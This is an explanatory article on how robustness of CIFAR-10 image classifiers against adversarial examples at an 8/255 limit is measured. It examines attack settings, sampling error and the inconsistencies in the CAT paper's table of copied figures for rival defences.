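# Comparing defences against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity 8/255: where the numbers come from and how far they can be compared

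## What is measured: CIFAR-10, the 8/255 limit and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still switch the network's answer from "ship" to "truck". Researchers have proposed many defences, which they usually compare by the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. This share depends on the attack, the network and the training as well as the defence, and many published tables combine figures that different authors obtained in different ways.

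### The images and the limit

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are for training and 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class, are for testing. A network that guesses at random therefore scores about 10%. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

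A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the lack of a precise threat model among the flaws that can invalidate an evaluation. In the threat model behind the usual CIFAR-10 figures, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most epsilon, which is 8/255 (about 0.0314) on a scale from 0 to 1. "L-infinity" means that the size of the overall change is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

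The attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because pixel values cannot be negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used this limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In their *cifar10 challenge* (2017), a public competition to attack their network, they specified that all pixels may change independently, so changing one value by the full 8 does not reduce how much the attacker may change the others.

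The limit has to be small for the task to make sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe the customary limits as small enough that the true label should stay the same. They also call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could instead shift the colours or distort the shapes, which the definition doesn't cover.

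### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Write f for the classifier, xᵢ for the i-th of n test images and yᵢ for its correct label. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if not. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

where δ ranges over all changes that keep every pixel value within epsilon of the original and inside its possible range. Because of the minimum, a single harmful δ is enough to lose the image. Making no change at all is also an allowed δ, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and an image that the network already gets wrong counts against it in both.

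Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker had to keep to whole-number pixel values, a typical value could take 17 settings, which gives about 17 to the power 3,072 versions of one image. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful δ, and count the images on which it fails. Finding a harmful δ proves that the network is not robust on that image, but when the attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

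This can reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence A classifies 8,700 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and adversarial examples within the limit exist for 4,500 of those. Its true robust accuracy is 42%, but a weak attack that finds adversarial examples for only 3,000 of the 4,500 gives a measured 57%. Defence B has a true robust accuracy of 46%, and a strong attack that misses only 100 vulnerable images gives a measured 47%. The published figures would put A ten points ahead of B, although A is four points behind.

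Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower of two figures for the same network is the better estimate. If one attack leaves a network at 57% and another leaves it at 44%, its robust accuracy is 44% or less. Running several attacks, and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail, can therefore never make the estimate worse. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), works in this way. Other methods give lower bounds by proving that no harmful change exists for a given image, but Croce and colleagues report that these bounds are often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained to make such proofs easier.

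Reported accuracy is the figure published with a defence, measured under an attack its developers chose. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the reader has to judge how close it is to the true value. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack succeeds more often as epsilon grows and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when epsilon is very large. If accuracy does not fall that far, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

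### How the attacks search

An attacker searches for an adversarial example by increasing an attack loss L(θ, x, y), a smooth score of how badly the network with weights θ does on image x with label y. The gradient of L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The error itself is a poor guide for this search because it is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the image nearly always leaves it unchanged.

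The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The sign comes from treating the loss as linear near x. The rise in the loss is then a sum of 3,072 separate terms, gradient times change, and each term is largest when its pixel value moves by the full epsilon in the direction of its gradient, so a value of 120 becomes 112 or 128. This would be the best possible change if the loss were linear inside the limit. Because the loss curves, a single step can raise it less than another allowed change would.

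Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore applied the step repeatedly, in smaller portions, and clipped the image back into the limit after each one. Mądry and colleagues treat the same scheme as projected gradient descent (PGD), and under that name it became the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed one. For the l-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel value to its allowed range. For example, with a step size of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. FGSM takes a single step of size epsilon from the original image.

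A PGD attack has five settings, and readers can't tell what a paper measured unless it reports all of them. The number of steps usually appears in the name, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps. Together with the step size, this limits how far the attack can move. Starting from the original image, 20 steps of 0.001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.02, which is short of the 8/255 limit (about 0.0314). Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 (about 0.0078), while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used 20 steps of 0.003. Both attacks are called PGD-20, but their step sizes differ by a factor of more than two.

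The third setting is the random start, which means that the run begins at a random point within the limit instead of at the original image. A restart is a further complete run from a new starting point. With restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails. Papers do not all count restarts the same way. In their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues list attacks with 1 and with 20 restarts but none with 0, so their "1" seems to mean a single run.

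The last setting is the attack loss. Most authors use the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If the network gives the correct class 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the answer is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 55%, the answer is wrong and the cross-entropy is only 0.80. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss avoids this problem. It is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Experiments are needed to determine how much each setting changes the measured robust accuracy.

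### Adversarial training and the two networks

The most widely used defence builds the attack into training. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

in which the inner maximum is the attacker's search and the outer minimum fits the weights to whatever that search returns, on average (E) over the training data. They approximated the inner part with 7 PGD steps of size 2 for each training image, a setting to keep apart from the 20 steps of their test.

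The network they trained was a residual network, a stack of blocks that each add a learned correction to their input. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, found that fewer, wider blocks did better than very many thin ones. In their notation WRN-d-k, d is the number of convolutional layers and k the widening factor. The blocks come in three groups, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels (parallel filter outputs), so WRN-34-10 has 34 convolutional layers and groups 160, 320 and 640 channels wide. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as six times the number of blocks per group, plus four, so five blocks per group give a depth of 34 and four give 28.

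The number of parameters in a wide residual network (WRN) grows in proportion to its depth and to the square of its width. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 36.5 million parameters for WRN-28-10. WRN-34-10 has one more block in each group, which adds about 9.7 million parameters and brings the total to roughly 46 million.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, an older and simpler network than WRN-34-10. It has 13 convolutional layers and 3 fully connected ones, without the shortcuts of a residual network. Defence papers use it as a second test network that needs less computation. The original version takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 138 million parameters, about 103 million of them in the first fully connected layer. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same convolutional layers, which have about 15 million parameters,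 output 512 values instead of 25,088, and whoever adapts the network decides how to design the fully connected part. The name "VGG-16" therefore describes a CIFAR-10 network less precisely than "WRN-34-10" does.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty in robust accuracy, because the test images are a sample. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points on the full 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000.

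Tests on 1,000 images are not rare, because long attacks take a lot of computation. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) cites an outside check of its network that used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and found 52.9% robust accuracy on a subset of that size. The 95% interval around this figure runs from about 49.8% to 56.0%, which is wide enough to cover several places in a typical ranking.

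Two defences can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ contribute to the gap in accuracy. If 800 of the 10,000 images are classified correctly under attack with defence A alone, and 700 with defence B alone, A leads by 1.0 point with a standard error of about 0.4. This calculation requires the result for each image, which a table of percentages does not contain. The standard error also does not account for a weak attack or for variation between training runs.

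### How the setting became customary

The 8/255 limit and the Wide ResNet are conventions that later work adopted, not requirements of the definitions. Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification, so they widened the layers of a standard residual network tenfold and trained and tested it at 8/255. Through the challenge they released the code and, in December 2017, the weights, which gave other researchers a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues then used the same architecture for TRADES, their variant of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues later observed that researchers commonly tested new attacks on the two groups' public models, and they adopted 8/255 for their leaderboard as a limit already established in the literature.

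The copies differ slightly from the original. Mądry and colleagues derived their network from a model labelled "w32-10 wide", while Zhang and colleagues call the same architecture WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues also set the limit at 0.031, or 7.905 on the 0 to 255 scale, instead of 8. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 87.3% on clean images to 45.8% under their 20-step attack at a limit of 8, or about 5 points per unit. If accuracy falls at a roughly even rate, lowering the limit by 0.095 raises it by about half a point, which is about one standard error on the full test set.

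## Tables compiled from separate papers: a Wide ResNet and VGG-16 comparison row by row

Papers that propose a defence nearly always compare it with earlier ones, and many researchers copy the earlier defences' figures from other papers into their own tables. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, compiled such a table for Customized Adversarial Training (CAT), a variant of adversarial training that they tested on a Wide ResNet and on VGG-16. Most of the table's rows match figures in earlier papers, so it illustrates how copying affects a comparison.

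### The method and its test

CAT gives each training image its own limit εᵢ, because some images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that training on them at the full 8/255 would distort the boundary. Every εᵢ starts at zero. Whenever an image comes up in training, a 10-step PGD attack runs with a limit of εᵢ + 0.005. If the attack fails, εᵢ rises by 0.005, up to a maximum of 8/255, and if it succeeds, εᵢ stays where it was. CAT also softens the label. Instead of a target probability of 1 for the correct class, it trains towards

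ỹᵢ = (1 − cεᵢ) yᵢ + cεᵢ · Dirichlet(1)

where yᵢ is the usual label, c is 10, and Dirichlet(1) stands for ten random shares that add up to 1. At the maximum εᵢ, the random shares make up 31% of the label, and the correct class keeps about 72% on average. Cheng and colleagues trained one version with the cross-entropy (CAT-CE) and one with the cross-entropy plus the Carlini-Wagner margin loss (CAT-MIX).

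On VGG-16, they trained the comparison networks themselves, using the usual settings for adversarial training and the official code for TRADES. On the Wide ResNet, they used WRN-34-10, the same architecture as Mądry's and Zhang's groups, and copied "the best performance listed in the papers" for seven other methods. They also attacked two of these methods on the Wide ResNet themselves, at perturbation limits from 0 to 0.07, but they plotted those results as curves and used the copied figures in the table. Their own PGD-20 attack started from a random point and took steps of ε/5, or 1.6/255. A second 20-step attack used the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss.

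| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | C and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 95.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| Dynamic adversarial training | 84.51% | 55.03% | 51.98% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% (20) | 51.98% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 91.00% | 57.5% (*20) | 56.2% (*20) |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | not given |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% (20) | 54.58% |
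| IAAT | 91.34% | 48.53% (*10) | 56.80% |
| CAT-CE | 93.48% | 73.38% (*20) | 61.88% (*20) |
| CAT-MIX | 89.61% | 73.16% (*20) | 71.67% (*20) |

The numbers in brackets are attack steps, and the asterisk means "random-restart", according to the caption. The rival methods are all variants of adversarial training. Dynamic adversarial training uses weak adversarial examples first and stronger ones later, and bilateral adversarial training alters the label as well as the image. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) adds a penalty weighted most heavily towards images the network gets wrong. MMA (max-margin adversarial training) and IAAT (instance-adaptive adversarial training) give each image its own perturbation limit, as CAT does.

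Cheng and colleagues base their main claim on this table. They report 73% robust accuracy under PGD and 71% under C and W, against 58.6% and 56.8% for "the current best model", while clean accuracy falls only from 95.93% to 93.48%. No network in the table achieves 73%, 71% and 93.48% together. The clean accuracy of 93.48% belongs to CAT-CE, which scores 61.88% under C and W. The 71% belongs to CAT-MIX, whose clean accuracy of 89.61% is lower than that of bilateral adversarial training and IAAT. The figures for the "current best model" also come from two different models, MART for PGD and IAAT for C and W.

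### Where the rows come from

Four of the seven copied rows match *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MART and compared it on WRN-34-10 with adversarial training, dynamic adversarial training and TRADES. Eleven of the twelve figures in these rows agree with that paper to the second decimal. The bilateral row is close to results in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018). For MMA and IAAT, Cheng and colleagues cite the original papers, and the only setting they give is IAAT's ten steps.

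| Row | Matching source | Network | PGD steps and step size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 of 0.8/255 | all three figures |
| Dynamic | Wang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 of 0.8/255 | clean and PGD; C and W is 51.34% in the source |
| TRADES | Wang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 of 0.8/255 | all three figures |
| MART | Wang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 of 0.8/255 | all three figures |
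| Bilateral | Wang and Zhang | WRN-28-10 | 20 of 2/255 | close: 91.2% clean and 57.8% PGD |
| MMA | unchecked | Wide ResNet | not given | unchecked |
| IAAT | unchecked | Wide ResNet | 10, step size not given | unchecked |
| CAT-CE, CAT-MIX | Cheng and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 20 of 1.6/255 | their own tests |

The limit is 8/255 in every row. The attacks in the traced rows use a random start, and none of the papers mentions restarts for them. In both source papers for the C and W column, the attack is PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Wang and Zhang state that the test set has 10,000 images, while the other two papers refer to the test set without giving the number of images attacked.

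One group tested adversarial training, dynamic adversarial training, TRADES and MART with the same attack on the same type of network, though a reader can't tell this from the table. The order of these four defences, from 52.68% up to 58.56%, is therefore better supported than any comparison between them and the remaining rows.

Even these four rows may not be uniform. Wang and colleagues also list accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack, and some of their figures match those in earlier papers. Their row for adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 87.30% and an FGSM accuracy of 56.10%, the same as the 87.3% and 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues published for their own network. But its PGD-20 accuracy is 6.9 points higher than the one Mądry and colleagues published. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2019), which introduced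 dynamic adversarial training, reports the same FGSM accuracy for that method as Wang and colleagues, 63.53%, but different clean and PGD-20 accuracies. Two separately trained networks rarely agree to the last digit on thousands of images, so some of the figures that Cheng and colleagues copied may already have been copies.

### Figures that do not fit together

Cheng and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for the 52.68% for adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% under PGD-20. About half of the difference comes from the choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the network at some point in training. For each attack, Wang and colleagues report the accuracy at the end of training and the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached. For adversarial training these are 49.31% and 52.68%, and the compiled table contains the higher one. The remaining 3.5 points could come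 from differences in training, the smaller attack steps (0.8/255 instead of 2/255), or both.

Wang and Zhang also trained a WRN-28-10 with adversarial training and measured 47.6% with Mądry and colleagues' step size. Adversarial training therefore has published PGD-20 accuracies of 45.8%, 47.6%, 49.3% and 52.7%, all on Wide ResNets at a limit of 8/255. The figures for dynamic adversarial training vary nearly as much. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* reports 48.70% under PGD-20, and Wang and colleagues report 55.03%. Two rows from different papers can thus differ by six or seven points when the method is the same.

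The compiled table lists a C and W accuracy of 51.98% for both dynamic adversarial training and TRADES. This matches the source for TRADES, but Wang and colleagues report 51.34% for dynamic adversarial training. Accidentally copying the TRADES value from the row below would explain the error, although nothing in the paper confirms it. The error is only 0.64 points, but it hides a small lead for TRADES.

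The bilateral row leaves out the best result in its source. Wang and Zhang trained networks at several limits and tested them all at 8/255. The one trained at 4/255 did best, with 92.9% clean accuracy, 66.9% under PGD-20 and 64.2% under 20 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Both robust accuracies are well above the 58.6% and 56.8% that Cheng and colleagues give for the model they present as the current best. The 20-step figures were too high, since the network's accuracy kept falling under longer attacks. But after 1,000 steps it was 61.4% with the cross-entropy loss and 59.3% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, still higher than the figures for Cheng and colleagues' best model.

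The asterisk has no consistent meaning. The caption defines it as "random-restart", but according to the text all attacks use "random-start". The difference matters because restarts make an attack stronger. Wang and Zhang describe random starts and no restarts, but their row has an asterisk. The rows for Wang and colleagues have none, although they also used random starts. Neither meaning fits every row, so the asterisks on the two CAT rows do not show how many times the attack ran.

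IAAT scores 8.3 points higher under C and W than under PGD. A small difference in this direction is normal. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, scores 46.8% under C and W and 45.8% under PGD-20. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) covers 19 published networks under the same attacks, and none scores more than about one point higher with the Carlini-Wagner loss than with the cross-entropy loss. IAAT's two figures might come from different networks, or the C and W attack might have been much weaker than the PGD attack. If both figures describe one network, its robust accuracy is at most 48.53%, and the 56.8% in Cheng and colleagues' claim is at least eight points too high.

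### Whether MMA faced a stronger attack

MMA has the lowest PGD accuracy of any defence in the table, at 47.18%, which is 5.5 points below ordinary adversarial training. If MMA's developers tested it with a stronger attack than was used on the other defences, the table makes MMA look worse than it is. The table doesn't give the number of attack steps or the loss used, but two comparisons that tested defences under the same attacks are relevant.

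On a smaller network, Wang and colleagues ran the same PGD-20 attack against MMA and four other methods. MMA reached 48.33% and adversarial training 47.55%. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, MMA reached 45.77% and adversarial training 45.98%. The two methods differed by less than one point in both tests, far less than the 5.5-point gap.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* tests an MMA network with four attack losses. The network's accuracy is 50.13% under cross-entropy and 47.85% under Jitter, the strongest of the four. For most of the other networks, Jitter lowered accuracy by less than one point more than the best of the other three losses did, so the result for MMA depends more than usual on the attack. The figure of 47.18% is close to this network's accuracy under Jitter, which is consistent with a stronger attack on MMA than on its rivals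 but does not prove that there was one.

The choice of source matters as much. If the row for adversarial training used the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported themselves, MMA would be 1.4 points ahead of adversarial training.

### The gap between PGD and C and W

CAT-CE classifies 73.38% of the images correctly under PGD and 61.88% under C and W. Both attacks have the same perturbation limit, so PGD could have found any adversarial example that C and W found. The gap of 11.5 points means that PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 1,150 images in a test set of 10,000. The gap is 4.0 points for MART, 4.4 for TRADES and 2.0 for adversarial training. Since one change of loss revealed so many misses for CAT-CE, a different loss may reveal more, and the true accuracy could still be far below 61.88%.

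Softened labels are a likely explanation. If a network has learned to spread its probability across classes, an attack can raise the cross-entropy by shifting probability from the correct class to the nine wrong ones without any of them overtaking it, so the prediction stays correct. An attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss directly tries to raise a wrong class above the correct one. Cheng and colleagues noticed that networks trained with smoothed labels do better against PGD than against Carlini-Wagner attacks, and designed CAT-MIX in response.

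CAT-MIX reduces the gap to 1.5 points, but it does this by training on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which the second attack also uses. The result shows that the network resists attacks using these two losses, but an attack using a third loss might lower its accuracy further.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* reports two networks with a gap between their accuracy under attacks using the cross-entropy loss and the Carlini-Wagner loss. Jin and Rinard's network fell from 52.33% to 47.78%, and then to 7.54% under Jitter. The network by Pang and colleagues had a larger initial gap, from 61.62% to 55.44%, but lost only one more point under Jitter. The size of the gap does not predict how far accuracy will fall, so a large gap is a reason to run more attacks rather than evidence that the defence has failed.

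### The checks on CAT's robustness

Cheng and colleagues tested for gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though adversarial examples exist. One test was a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. They created 10,000 adversarial examples on naturally trained networks. With CAT training, the Wide ResNet classified 88.66% of them correctly and VGG-16 classified 86.58%, in both cases more than with adversarial training or TRADES.

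A transfer attack doesn't use the defended network's gradients, so it should do worse than a direct attack. If it does better, the direct attack is failing. CAT passed this test, but Cheng and colleagues only report transfer from an undefended network, which is easier to resist than transfer from a defended one. Mądry and colleagues' network had 86.0% accuracy on adversarial examples from a naturally trained network, barely below its clean accuracy, but 64.2% on examples from a second adversarially trained copy. Wang and Zhang found the same pattern with their defence, which had 88.8% accuracy on examples from an undefended network and 71.0% on examples from another defended network.

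They also increased the number of PGD steps on VGG-16 from 10 to 500, which lowered accuracy by only about two points. This makes it unlikely that PGD had stopped too early on that network, but it does not test the choice of loss, and the main result is for a Wide ResNet. Wang and Zhang had pointed out that gradient-based attacks are likely to fail once the gradient becomes extremely small, however many iterations they run.

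The same objection applies to the paper's plot of the loss around an image. CAT's loss is lower and smoother than that of other methods, which Cheng and colleagues take as strong evidence of robustness. A robust network would have a smooth, low loss, but so could a network that merely gives PGD little gradient to follow.

### The 2022 version

Cheng, Lei and colleagues added longer attacks and restarts for VGG-16 when they published *CAT* at the IJCAI conference in 2022. They trained and tested all four networks themselves, so this table does not have the problems of copied rows.

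| VGG-16 network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C and W, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts | C and W, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 93.34% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 80.32% | 36.36% | 37.89% | 36.12% | 36.8% |
| TRADES | 84.85% | 38.81% | 39.49% | 37.95% | 38.94% |
| CAT | 85.44% | 75.54% | 51.81% | 75.17% | 50.08% |

Giving PGD ten times as many steps and 20 restarts lowers CAT's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but switching to the Carlini-Wagner loss lowers it by about 24. The stable PGD accuracy therefore doesn't show that PGD found all the adversarial examples. CAT's lead over TRADES shrinks from 37 points under the longer PGD attack to 11 under the matching Carlini-Wagner attack. Under DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, CAT scores 70.19%, which is also below its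 PGD accuracy.

To explain why CAT works, Cheng and colleagues test its parts on VGG-16 under PGD in the 2022 version. Adversarial training alone scores 36.63%, the individual limits raise this to 38.59%, and smoothed labels raise it to 43.0%. The complete method scores 75.54%, and they conclude that the gain comes from the combination. But they give no C and W accuracy for the separate parts. The complete method's gain over adversarial training is less than half as large under C and W as under PGD, so this experiment cannot distinguish an effect on robustness from an effect on PGD.

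The transfer figures are unchanged from 2020, although the stated limit changed from 0.03 to 8/255. On VGG-16, the transfer accuracy of 86.58% is now higher than the clean accuracy of 85.44% in the new table. If both figures describe the same network, the transferred perturbations corrected more predictions than they made wrong, so they are a very weak attack.

The training rule also differs for images that the network finds hard. When an attack succeeds, the 2020 rule leaves the image's limit unchanged, while the 2022 rule resets it to zero. For example, if an image has a limit of 0.015 and the network gets it wrong when the attack uses 0.020, the 2020 rule keeps the limit at 0.015, and the label is 15% random. The 2022 rule resets the limit to zero, which removes the label smoothing, so the network trains on the adversarial image with the ordinary label.

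Yet the Wide ResNet results are still 89.61%, 73.16% and 71.67%, now in a single row labelled CAT. Two training procedures, or even two runs of one procedure, are unlikely to produce the same three figures. Either only the description changed, or the figures come from the earlier procedure, and the paper doesn't say which. The CAT-CE row is gone, but the introduction still claims its clean accuracy of 93.48%.

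The introduction also still gives 58.6% and 56.8% for the "current best model". That comparison was already out of date, since *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, from the year before, includes a network that kept 63.31% accuracy under the strongest of the paper's losses. A compiled table can become outdated when newer results appear, or when the method in its last row changes but the figures don't. The 2022 version comes with public code, so others can run the method as published.

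### Why researchers copy figures, and what a compiled table can support

Retraining every competing defence takes a lot of computation. Training against a 10-step attack takes 11 gradient computations per network update, ten for the attack and one for the weights, while ordinary training takes one. Cheng and colleagues trained for at least 180 passes through the 50,000 training images, or about 99 million gradient computations on single images for one network. They used one graphics card, and their table includes seven competing defences.

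Another obstacle is that code may not be available yet. Wang and Zhang promised to release theirs only after publication. Reviewers also tend to expect a comparison with the newest methods, and copying published figures provides one with little extra work. Cheng and colleagues give a further reason, which is that many recent papers had adopted CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet as a standard setting and reported their results for it. Copying can seem harmless because these papers appear to use the same test.

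Copying a defence's published figure can also be fairer than retraining the defence. Its developers had every reason to tune it well, whereas someone retraining a rival may choose poor settings and make it look weak. But the developers also chose the attack, and a weak attack raises the figure as effectively as good training does.

A compiled table can still be useful if the reader treats each figure as an upper bound for one trained network under one attack. It shows which papers to consult, and rows that share a source, as four do here, can be compared more reliably than the table as a whole. Differences of six or seven points between rows from different sources mean little, since the figures for adversarial training and dynamic adversarial training each vary by that much between papers. The differences between TRADES, bilateral adversarial training and MART in the PGD column are all within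 that range.

CAT-MIX leads MART by 14.6 points under PGD and by 17.1 points under C and W, more than the differences between sources can explain. It is still unclear how many adversarial examples the attacks on CAT missed, and finding out would require stronger attacks on CAT itself.

### How later comparisons changed

Some researchers began to re-test rival defences instead of copying their published results. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT) and compared it with MART by attacking the WRN-34-10 that MART's developers had released. The network scored 83.62% on clean images, 58.24% under PGD-20 and 53.67% under C and W. MART's developers had reported 84.17%, 58.56% and 54.58%. Copying those figures would have changed little in this case because the re-test followed the original settings, but only running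 it could confirm that.

Other papers continued to copy figures but disclosed it. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) tests all its networks under the same attack except FAT on WRN-34-10. It states that the figures in that row come from the FAT paper, which used a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. This note lets a reader judge the row, and most rows in the *CAT* table have no such note.

More recent comparisons test every method with the same set of attacks, usually including AutoAttack, and repeat the training. They use ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, more often than VGG-16. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives an error range for each figure. For MART on WRN-34-10, it reports 56.45 ± 0.16% under 100 steps of PGD and 51.21 ± 0.23% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack changes the result by about five points, many times the error range.

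The choice of attack can also change the order of the methods. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) averages three training runs on ResNet-18, with standard deviations below 0.3 points. Under PGD-20, MART leads with 55.15%, followed by TRADES with 52.82% and adversarial training with 52.72%. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads with 48.96%, followed by adversarial training with 47.95% and MART with 47.63%. The PGD-20 order matches the one in the *CAT* table, where the rows for these three methods came from a single source. Rows that share an attack can be compared with one another, but their ranking holds only for that attack.

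## Experiments that change only the attack: steps, step size, restarts and loss

If a ranking holds only for the attack used to produce it, readers need to know how much each attack setting can change a score. Researchers can measure this by attacking the same trained network twice and changing only one setting, so that any difference in score comes from the attack. Published experiments rarely isolate a setting this way. They often change two settings at once, or run a slower attack on fewer images than a faster one, which leaves the size of an effect uncertain even when its direction is clear.

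### Steps

Mądry and colleagues attacked their network with 7 steps of 2/255, the same attack they had used to train it, and measured 50.0% accuracy. With 20 steps of the same size, accuracy fell to 45.8%. This 4.2-point drop is larger than TRADES's 3.7-point lead over adversarial training in Cheng and colleagues' table.

Increasing the number of steps beyond about 20 usually strengthens the attack only slightly. The pre-trained network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* scored 57.4% under 20 steps and 57.2% under 100. Croce and Hein ran the attack for 1,000 steps on Mądry and colleagues' network and on the TRADES network, with seven fixed step sizes from epsilon/100 to 2 epsilon. The loss stopped rising after a few steps except when the step size was extremely small, and such small steps did not give a better final result. They conclude that the number of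 steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Some networks are exceptions, such as Wang and Zhang's best bilateral network, which kept losing accuracy under longer attacks. A 20-step result alone doesn't show whether accuracy has levelled off, so a longer run is worth the extra computation. Even after accuracy levels off, an attack with a different loss may still reduce it further, as happened with CAT on VGG-16.

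### Step size

Multiplying the step size by the number of steps gives the farthest a pixel value can travel. For example, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used 20 steps of 0.007, for a total of 0.14, or about 4.5 times the limit of 8/255.

| Recipe | Steps and step size | Limit | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 7 of 2/255 | 8/255 | 1.75 epsilon |
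| Mądry and colleagues, test | 20 of 2/255 | 8/255 | 5 epsilon |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), test | 20 of 0.003 | 0.031 | 1.9 epsilon |
| Wang and colleagues (MART), test | 20 of 0.8/255 | 8/255 | 2 epsilon |
| Cheng and colleagues (CAT), test | 20 of 1.6/255 | 8/255 | 4 epsilon |
| Wu and colleagues, test | 20 of 0.007 | 8/255 | 4.5 epsilon |

A total distance of one epsilon would be enough if the attack began at the original image and no gradient changed sign. With a random start, a pixel value may begin at the wrong end of its range and need two epsilons to cross it. Gradients also change sign during the attack, and each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo.

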